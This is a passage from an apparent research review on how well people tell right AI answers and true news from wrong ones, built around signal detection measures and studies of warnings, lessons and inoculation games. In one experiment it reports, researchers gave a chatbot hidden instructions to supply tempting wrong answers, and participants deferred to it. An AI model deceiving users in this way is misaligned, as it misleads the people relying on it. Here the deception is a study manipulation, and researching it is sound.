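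These questions are deliberately hard, and everyday ones are often easier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Those scores may understate how well models do on easy questions in general, because the exam includes only tasks that at least one earlier model got wrong. AI search agents were wrong much more often on questions about civic information. In *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of 4,097 such questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.4 73%, though both models are older than the ones on the recent leaderboard.

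How much a user loses by rejecting an answer also depends on what they would do instead. On 150 of the civic questions, human participants were right 93% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, so a person who set the AI aside and did the work themselves could expect to do better. On the simple tasks, however, someone who distrusted a leading model and relied on their own count would probably make more mistakes. People working alone with pen and paper solved 90.8% of the original questions, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped any question that fewer than three people in four could solve.

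### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As an AI improves, a sensible user should let through a larger share of its errors. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 answers, with a d′ of 1.03 and a cost ratio of 20 throughout.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Best c | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 357 of 900 | 10 of 100 |
| 30 | −0.47 | 812 of 970 | 14 of 30 |
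| 10 | −1.56 | 971 of 990 | 9 of 10 |

This user catches nine errors in ten when 10% of answers are wrong, but only about one in seven when 1% are wrong (the table rounds 8.5 up to 9). Anyone who judged the user only by the share of errors caught would see a serious decline, although the user has become no less discerning or careful. The number of errors that get through hardly changes, even though the AI makes a tenth as many, so the benefit of the better AI comes almost entirely from the right answers the user can now accept.

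Doubts are also justified less often as the AI becomes more accurate. The user at the start of the 100-answer example rejects 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, 31% of those rejections are justified. If 1% are wrong, only 4% of the rejections are justified. A person who checks each doubt and finds it groundless 24 times out of 25 may well stop checking.

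If that happens, d′ falls, and the table is too optimistic. Research on automation has found that people scrutinize a system less as their trust in it grows. Practice may not make up for this, because people who rarely see errors have little chance to learn to recognize them. The remaining errors can also be erratic. When Kelly and colleagues gave the top five models four versions of each simple task, four times each, the models got all 16 attempts right on only 80.5% to 92.4% of the tasks. A model that has answered one question correctly may therefore still get a slightly different one wrong.

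### Which way people lean to begin with

Extra caution helps only people who trust too readily for the task. With news, people on average lean toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. But they were somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

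Pfänder and Altay measured this tilt, which they call skepticism bias, by comparing how far the ratings of true and false items fell from perfect scores. Before weighting for study size, true items averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.40 too low, and false items averaged 0.36, which is 0.36 too high, so the tilt was 0.04. Because most of the studies supplied only average ratings, they measured discernment with the difference score that Higham and colleagues criticize. For the studies with individual ratings, they also calculated d′ and c, and the main findings held.

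Politics affected the tilt but had no clear effect on discernment. Participants were skeptical of news that went against their political side but showed no reliable tilt either way on news that favored it. The tilt was also stronger for headlines with pictures than for headlines alone. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve discernment by getting people to accept true news than by getting them to reject false news. The formula for c* gives another reason to worry about the tilt, because if nearly all the news a person reads is true, someone who doubts news in general will mostly be doubting true stories.

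With AI, some recent experiments appear to show the opposite problem. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, which was almost always wrong because such details rarely appear in the online text that language models learn from.

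When no money was at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% of the time with it. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, those with the AI consulted it less and were right 17% of the time, up from 10% without the incentives. But under those rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong, and anyone who declined every question would have broken even. The results imply that people with the AI lost about 6 cents a question, and people without it about 1 cent.

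Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this deference "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, most of them with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71.0% with access to a chatbot that was right, and 31.5% with access to one that was wrong.

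The two rates of following advice give a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14. If half the advice is wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is 0, so these participants were much too willing to follow advice. But some of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the 79.8% rate of following wrong advice overstates how often the chatbot misled them. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot did harm.

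Following a bad AI, as people did in these experiments, is different from trusting a good one too much. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a failing AI so that no one could explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants never saw the model's name, and someone who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to expect a good answer. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5, often got the same questions right, except the hardest one. Because the advice in the experiments was almost never right, there is no hit rate for calculating d′ or c. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually correct.

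In Shaw and Nave's study, half of the chatbot's advice was wrong, yet the group with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than the group without it. If people behaved the same way however accurate the chatbot was, it would help them on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right nine times in ten, and accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally bad, the best c for people with a d′ of 0.62 would be about −3.5, which means accepting almost everything. The participants who seemed to surrender would then have rejected its advice slightly too often.

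Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people can get better at telling right advice from wrong, not just become more or less willing to follow advice. Some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They followed right advice 92.2% of the time and wrong advice 57.7%, compared with 87.6% and 80.0% in the control group. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group. Because these participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

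*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included an AI adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions with one adviser. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the good adviser 67% of the time and on the bad one 21%. Those who got no feedback did not learn to tell the two apart. Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This suggests that people start out lenient with AI, and that in ordinary use, where feedback is often missing, many will stay lenient whether or not the AI is reliable.

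Yet people also underuse good AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyzed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than people were with its help. Kong and colleagues estimate that the right level of trust would have added about 2.6 points to people's accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

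They also found that some undertrust is useful when a person and an AI draw on the same evidence, such as the same textbook derivation. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence than it seems. People who overlook this count the shared evidence twice, and giving the AI less weight partly corrects the mistake.

The results may conflict partly because participants saw the advice at different times. Berger and colleagues' participants had to answer before seeing it, which may explain some of the reluctance they showed. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before working out an answer, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Reluctance in experiments that require people to answer first is therefore weak evidence that everyday users are too cautious.

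## Do warnings and lessons about AI errors help people spot them?

Researchers have warned people about AI errors in several ways, from a single sentence to a two-hour workshop. Some of these warnings and lessons seem to make people slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Others have little effect or make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. One short lesson led students to reject many more right answers without clearly helping them reject wrong ones.

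### Messages that people read once

Lessons in "AI literacy" teach people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All the students read an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how it works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. These students spent a little over four minutes reading, and the others spent about one minute. Each student then worked on eight math puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

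Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference is less likely to be chance. A rough calculation from these group averages gives a discernment score (d′) of 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it, while caution (c) rises from −0.51 to −0.15. The lesson made students more cautious, but nothing suggests that it made them more discerning, and the sample is too small to establish that their discernment fell.

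The extra caution probably lowered their scores. A student who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four others, so anyone who rejected a right answer got the puzzle wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer helped only if the student then solved the puzzle, which happened in 22 of 69 cases. If that rate was the same in both groups, the average student would have solved about 3.8 of the eight puzzles without the lesson and 3.2 with it.

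Some of the wrong answers contained glaring errors. In one puzzle about weights, ChatGPT gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, the four possible ages were 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working gave one person's age as 6, and 21 students accepted the answer.

Students who took longer over the wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, and the same was true of the right answers. Puppart and Aru conclude that over-reliance comes partly from thinking too fast, but if taking longer mainly helped students find errors, one would not expect them to accept fewer right answers too. The lesson also did not make students take longer.

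Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall by seven percentage points, and with so few students the true effect could be much larger or zero. They also excluded five students who skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds, which left only the more patient readers in the lesson group and should have made the lesson look better than it was.

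Peters and Scharlau ran a larger test of a simpler message, using the image-sorting tasks and invented AI advice described earlier. They told all 131 participants that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. They also told 61 of them that human intuition is useful for spotting those errors, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The skeptical instruction made almost no difference to how often participants followed the AI's advice. Those who read it gave the same answer as the AI 85.1% of the time when the AI was right and 44.2% when it was wrong, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the other participants. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.2, and the instruction raised c by only 0.04.

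Peters and Scharlau's own analysis instead uses d′ to measure how well people sorted the images. Right advice improved this score, but by 0.13 less for people given the skeptical instruction. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 with the instruction and 0.68 without it, a difference that could be chance. The instruction therefore gave no reliable protection from wrong advice and slightly reduced the benefit of right advice. People given the instruction rejected less than one extra piece of right advice in every hundred.

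The instruction appeared to help in only one of the study's four experiments, a laboratory task with geometric shapes. When Peters and Scharlau ran the same task online, the effect reversed, so it is probably close to zero.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI gained more from its correct advice and lost more from its wrong advice. This is consistent with trust mostly affecting how much advice people follow, rather than how well they tell good advice from bad.

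### Warnings attached to every answer

People who read a message once may forget it as they work. Two experiments instead put a warning on every answer, as chatbots do in small print.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 answers to general questions. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, but the researchers had told it to make up details in 12 of them, creating minor errors in six and major errors in six. In a sample answer about Napoleon's height, which was about 5 feet 6 inches, the minor error was 5 feet 4 and the major error was 7 feet 2. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

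In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate by eye the number of beans or candies in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad. For 100 participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

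The table compares people who saw no warning with people who saw one. Accepting an answer means rating it somewhat or completely accurate in the first experiment, switching to the AI's answer on the logic questions, and moving more than halfway toward the AI's number on the jars. Advice about a jar counts as right if following it would have improved the person's estimate. d′ and c are rough calculations from group averages.

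| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, minor errors | 72% → 72% | 50% → 46% | 0.59 → 0.69 | −0.30 → −0.24 |
| Nahar and colleagues, major errors | 72% → 72% | 27% → 23% | 1.20 → 1.33 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 | −0.28 → −0.20 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 0.56 → 0.57 | −0.56 → −0.36 |

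In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the warning lowered people's ratings of both minor and major errors but not of correct answers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With a more lenient cut-off that also counts "unsure" as acceptance, the warning raised d′ from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor errors and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. Discernment therefore improved at both cut-offs, which extra caution alone would not cause if the standard assumptions behind d′ hold.

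But the improvement was modest. People who saw the warning still accepted 46% of the minor errors. They clicked "dislike" on more of the false answers than others did, but did not reliably "like" or share fewer of them.

On the logic questions, the reminder used by Bo and colleagues had the best result of any warning described here, because people who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. They also gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice, which was not reliably true of people without the reminder.

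This result calls for caution because each person answered only two logic questions, and the increase in right advice followed could be chance. Bo and colleagues also judged success mainly by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio can rise when people merely become more cautious. In the 100-answer example, blanket doubt raises it from 1.5 to 1.9 with no gain in d′.

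They also made 12 comparisons of this ratio, because they tested three designs on the logic questions and used three definitions of acceptance for the jars. Only the reminder on the logic questions had a statistically significant effect, by the usual standard under which a design with no effect would still appear to have one 5% of the time. With 12 independent comparisons, the probability of at least one such false positive would be 46%. These comparisons overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but one significant result in 12 is still weak evidence.

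In the jar task, the same reminder produced almost pure blanket skepticism. People followed less of both the good and the bad advice, and d′ did not change. Each of those two declines could be due to chance, but the overall decline in how far people moved toward the AI's numbers is unlikely to be.

### When people can do the task without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, report more encouraging results from three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease, which only required judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. An imaginary AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. Its suggestions were correct for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells.

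In the first experiment, 175 university students received different information about the AI before they started. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of its wrong advice. Those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct followed 20% of the wrong advice, and those who read nothing about its accuracy followed 29%. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the share of wrong advice people followed from about 30% to 17%. People followed between 98% and 99% of the right advice, with or without a warning.

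These experiments can't show whether the warnings improved discernment or just made people skeptical of all the AI's advice, because the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI. In the third experiment, one group did the same task without seeing any advice. Their answers still matched the AI's right advice 97% of the time and its wrong advice only 4% of the time. A participant who ignored the AI completely would therefore have lost almost no accuracy and would have looked like an excellent judge of when to trust it. The experiments do suggest that a warning can sometimes persuade people to use their own judgment when that judgment is good.

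Even this effect was unreliable. When the third experiment repeated the general warning, people followed 32% of the wrong advice with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then switched off the AI and showed everyone more pictures of the kind it had got wrong. The error rate on these was 6% for people who had never had the AI's help, 15% for those who had used it with a warning, and 24% for those who had used it without one. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias, because only the group without a warning did reliably worse than the group without AI. But the way to test the warning is to compare the groups that used the AI with and without it, and those did not reliably differ.

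They also recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right, but in the first experiment the difference between the effects of those two messages could also be due to chance.

People can have a fair idea of how often an AI is wrong and still accept its mistakes. At the end of the first experiment, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy gave an average estimate of 22%, the closest of the three groups to the true figure of 17%, but they had followed more wrong advice than either of the other groups.

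### Practice in judging AI

People might learn more from practicing with an AI than from reading about its faults. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then discussed common problems in AI answers.

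The pupils then practiced in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, which is the text a user sends to a chatbot. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if necessary. This showed them right away whether their predictions were correct. Such feedback also seemed to help in the experiments described earlier in which people learned whether an AI had been right.

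Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were good, and the other half left out information the chatbot needed. The problems had not appeared in the workshop, so the pupils who had attended had to apply what they had learned to new material.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They also accepted slightly fewer good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could be chance. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference could be chance too. The workshop therefore reduced acceptance of poor prompts, but it is not certain that pupils got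 better at telling the two kinds apart.

The evidence is stronger for pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers. These judgments depended more on the quality of the prompt among pupils who had attended the workshop. Poor prompts usually led to poor answers, so this suggests better discernment. But the analysis covers only answers to prompts that pupils had accepted, and the workshop changed which prompts they accepted, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers.

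The workshop also taught pupils what to do when they had doubts. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Without the workshop, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about 4 points lower out of 20, a loss not seen among those who had attended. Practice may therefore make unnecessary doubt less harmful, because a person who rejects something good can write a decent replacement. Across all the science problems, the workshop group scored slightly higher, with 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

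It isn't clear how much of this was due to the practice. The workshop combined practice with explanation and lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian lesson, and the comparison group had no workshop. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may not have been typical. To find out whether practice works better than explanation, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to one or the other for the same amount of time.

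Lessons can also try to influence which questions people ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, then asked how likely they were to use ChatGPT in various situations. For higher-risk situations, the average was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in a group that saw neither. The lessons made no difference for lower-risk situations.

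This caution rises with the stakes, as it should. But Ayre and colleagues measured intentions rather than behavior, and we can't tell from their results whether participants could recognize a wrong answer to a risky question. Some people who decide not to ask will also miss a correct answer they needed.

### Why the results differ

Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since several of the studies were small and the general warning in the medical task did not work equally well both times it was tested. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Peters and Scharlau are more informative, with about 7,500 ratings and 28,000 decisions. One found a small benefit and the other a small loss. A brief general message probably has a small effect on discernment in most cases, and sometimes none.

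The wording of the messages can't explain all the differences, because the same reminder had different effects on logic questions and jars, but it may still matter. Peters and Scharlau encouraged people to trust their intuition, even though a typical participant working alone would have been right about 68% of the time, while the AI's advice was right about 80% of the time. Puppart and Aru suggest that lessons should also describe the tasks on which ChatGPT is reliable, so that people know when doubt is unnecessary.

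Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau suggest that a disclaimer may work better if it stays in view than if people see it only beforehand. The results partly fit this idea. The clearest signs of better discernment came from warnings attached to every answer, but the warning attached to the advice about jars only made people more cautious. None of these experiments compared showing a warning once with showing the same warning repeatedly.

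Repetition could also make a warning less effective. Participants saw the warning 18 times in Nahar and colleagues' experiment and four times in Bo and colleagues', whereas a regular chatbot user sees the same disclaimer every day. Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms. They think such a disclaimer may be most useful for new or occasional users.

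A warning can help people find an error only if they have some way to detect it. They may notice a flaw in the AI's reasoning when they look again at a logic question, and many know that Napoleon was not over seven feet tall, but they learn much less from looking again at a jar of beans. Nahar and colleagues similarly think their own result may depend on having participants who were unusually good at telling truth from falsehood. They argue that motivation to find errors is of little use without the ability or knowledge to do so.

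Being able to recognize the right answer doesn't seem to be enough, though. People could do so easily in the medical task, yet the warning barely helped in the third experiment. They may also need a reason to check the particular answer that is wrong, and a warning that never changes can't give them one.

Bo and colleagues reminded participants to verify the AI's advice but also asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could check it only by their own reasoning. The same reminder might work better for chatbot users who can look things up.

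The share of wrong answers also varied, from 17% in the medical task to 67% in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. This affects what the results mean for people who use a more accurate AI. It doesn't explain which messages worked, because half the answers were wrong in both the Estonian study, which had the worst results, and the logic questions, which had the best.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people respond as they did in these experiments. The Estonian lesson would lead students to reject about 16 more right answers and accept about 0.7 fewer wrong ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For the reminder on the jars, the threshold would be about 7 times as much harm.

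Nahar and colleagues' warning would do much better. With minor errors, people would accept about 0.4 fewer wrong answers in every hundred and reject about 0.3 more right ones, so the warning would do more good than harm even if both mistakes were equally bad. But this estimate is uncertain because, even with more than 400 participants, the measured effect on right answers has a margin of error of at least 3.5 percentage points either way. The warning could therefore lead people to reject three or four more right answers in every hundred. It would then break even only if accepting a wrong answer were about 8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

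## Do campaigns against misinformation make people doubt true news too?

Researchers have tested warnings and lessons about false news on far more people than they have tested warnings about AI. General warnings tend to lower belief in true news as well as false news, though only a little. Fact-checks of particular stories mostly lower belief in false ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether training games and videos make people more discerning or only more cautious.

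### General warnings and fact-checks

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment from May 2017 in which 2,561 Americans saw nine political headlines, three true and six false, laid out as Facebook posts. Some participants first read a general warning, modeled on one from Facebook, with tips for spotting misleading articles. For others, four of the false headlines carried a tag saying that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had disputed the story or rated it false. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

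The general warning lowered accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12. The difference could be chance, but nothing suggests that the warning improved discernment. The "Disputed" tag lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it by 0.24 points, and "Rated false" lowered them by 0.34. Neither tag reliably changed ratings of true headlines. Participants rated 29% of false headlines somewhat or very accurate when they saw no tag or warning, 19% when the headlines were tagged "Disputed", and 16% when they were tagged "Rated false".

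A tag shows readers a fact-checker's verdict on one headline, so they can trust only that headline less. This neither requires nor teaches any skill at spotting false news. With the general warning, readers learn that some headlines are false but have to work out which ones.

The warning did less damage among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, with almost no effect on their belief in true headlines. Perhaps the tags focused their suspicion on the tagged headlines. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this result, so it may be a fluke.

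Two-thirds of the headlines in this experiment were false, which makes the warning look more useful than it would be in a feed of mostly true news. If 90 of 100 headlines were true, the same effects would lower ratings of the true headlines by a total of 10.8 points and ratings of the false ones by 0.8.

In 2022, researchers ran a broader test with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips (short advice on judging news) or news coverage of misinformation. Each type came in a standard version and one the researchers had rewritten to try to avoid side effects. For instance, the standard tips explained how to spot misinformation, and the rewritten ones explained how to spot partisan bias.

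In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, and four lowered belief in true ones. The two fact-checks had the largest effect on false claims, at 0.35 and 0.37 points. Only they improved discernment, measured as the difference between average ratings of true and false claims, which also depends on how cautious participants are. In Poland, only the fact-checks lowered belief in false claims, while four of the six versions lowered belief in true ones. Standard news coverage of misinformation left Polish participants worse at telling true from false. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant, though they were in similar directions.

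Rewriting the posts made no reliable difference. The tips about bias even lowered belief in true claims in both the United States and Poland, without reliably lowering belief in false ones. But more than a third of participants failed a question about what they had read, so many may not have noticed how the versions differed.

The effects on true claims were small, at 0.10 to 0.16 points, and a week later neither the benefits nor the harm was detectable among the American participants. One exposure to a warning is therefore unlikely to leave anyone distrustful for long. People who see such messages every week may react differently, but this experiment can't show how.

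Lessons about news can teach people to recognize reliable reporting as well as falsehood. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 people tips for trusting reliable news, tips for doubting false news, or a mix of both. All three sets of tips improved discernment, and the mix did best when 75% of the news items were true. Knowing some marks of reliable reporting gives readers a reason to believe certain stories more, which a list of warning signs does not.

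### A game about spreading fake news

The best-known training of this kind is Bad News, a free browser game. The player acts as a fake-news publisher who has to attract followers without losing credibility. The player learns six techniques, such as impersonating someone, using emotional language and spreading conspiracy theories, and earns a badge for each. The game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a related five-minute game, teaches three techniques common in misinformation about COVID-19 and has the support of the World Health Organization.

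Both games draw on inoculation theory, which compares misinformation to a virus. A weak dose of a misleading argument is supposed to help people resist stronger ones later, as a vaccine would. Psychologists also call this prebunking because, unlike debunking, it comes before the falsehood. Some inoculations are short videos. Context's *Prebunking how to build resilience against online misinformation* gives the designers' account of five such videos, each of which covers one technique, such as scapegoating or presenting a false choice between two options.

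The game Bad News seemed to work well in its first large study. In Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), about 14,000 players volunteered to rate the reliability of five news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Their ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while their ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04. Several later studies also found that players rated false items as less reliable after the game.

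Researchers often paid little attention to true news in those later studies. Basol and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of true items but did not report them, and Maertens and colleagues (2021) left true items out of their main analysis, so neither paper could rule out blanket skepticism.

### A second look at the data

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the raw ratings from five papers on the two games, including ratings of true items. They measured discernment with AUC, which separates it from caution. They measured caution with a score from −1 to 1 that, like c, is higher for more skeptical people.

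The table gives the results for the first Bad News study and for four experiments that also had a comparison group, which played Tetris or no game. The "after" figures are averages of all the later tests.

| Experiment | Group | AUC, before → after | Caution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | 13,564 players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
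| | 102 others | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment | 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| | 60 others | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second experiment | 54 players | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| | 56 others | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| Basol and colleagues (2021), on Go Viral! | 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
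| | 235 others | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In all four comparisons, the players' caution increased more than the others' did. Across the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham combined, caution rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 among others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 among others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

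Maertens and colleagues had concluded that the game's protection could last 13 weeks if people kept taking tests. In the reanalysis, however, players' discernment did not reliably change at any point in those 13 weeks, although their extra caution lasted.

The evidence that players became more cautious is good, but the evidence that they did not become more discerning is weaker than the paper's title implies. Judging by the test statistic that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report, the 0.08 difference in AUC gains has a margin of error of about 0.30 standard deviations, so the games could be moderately helpful or slightly harmful. The players' AUC also improved slightly more than the other participants' in all four comparisons in the table, by 0.01 to 0.03, which is compatible with a small benefit that these experiments were too small to detect.

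In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a separate team, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), tested the game on 353 Canadian undergraduates and also found more caution with little if any gain in discernment. They point out that players may only have started to use the rating scale more strictly, without believing the items any less. If so, the loss of belief in true news is smaller than it seems, but so is the original success with false news.

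### Larger reanalyses that contradict each other

The researchers behind inoculation responded with a much larger data set. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Its co-authors include van der Linden, who ran the first Bad News study with Roozenbeek. The meta-analysis found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, and that neither made people more skeptical or credulous overall.

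This result and the earlier reanalysis may both be right about discernment, since a small improvement can go undetected in a handful of experiments and be clear in 33. They conflict on caution, because the earlier reanalysis found a substantial increase and the later one found none.

Another large reanalysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025), combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people. It found that both media literacy training and inoculation led people to call more items false, and that neither improved discernment. But the total overstates the evidence on inoculation, because only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one had received inoculation alone, according to the paper's supplement. The paper provides more evidence about media literacy training, which 7,894 people in the extended analysis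 had received.

That is still a problem for media literacy tips, which had looked promising. Nieman Lab's *The little things — pop-ups, notifications, warnings — work to fight fake news* (2020) covered research on the "Tips to spot false news" that Facebook released in 2017. The research concluded that short lessons like these could help around the world.

Two other large reviews can't settle the question because of what they measured. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations, but it used average ratings, so greater caution may account for part of the gain. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) also questioned its methods in a letter, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis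 on Misinformation*. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but its outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it, so a person who doubted everything would do very well on both.

Pfänder and Altay, whose work on people's general tendency to doubt news was discussed earlier, are preparing another reanalysis. Their plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), is to calculate d′ and c for each experiment and combine the results. By June 2025 they had data from 13 experiments, none of which tested games. Their slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), say it is "not (yet) clear" whether the interventions improve discernment or only make people more skeptical.

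### Where the disagreement comes from

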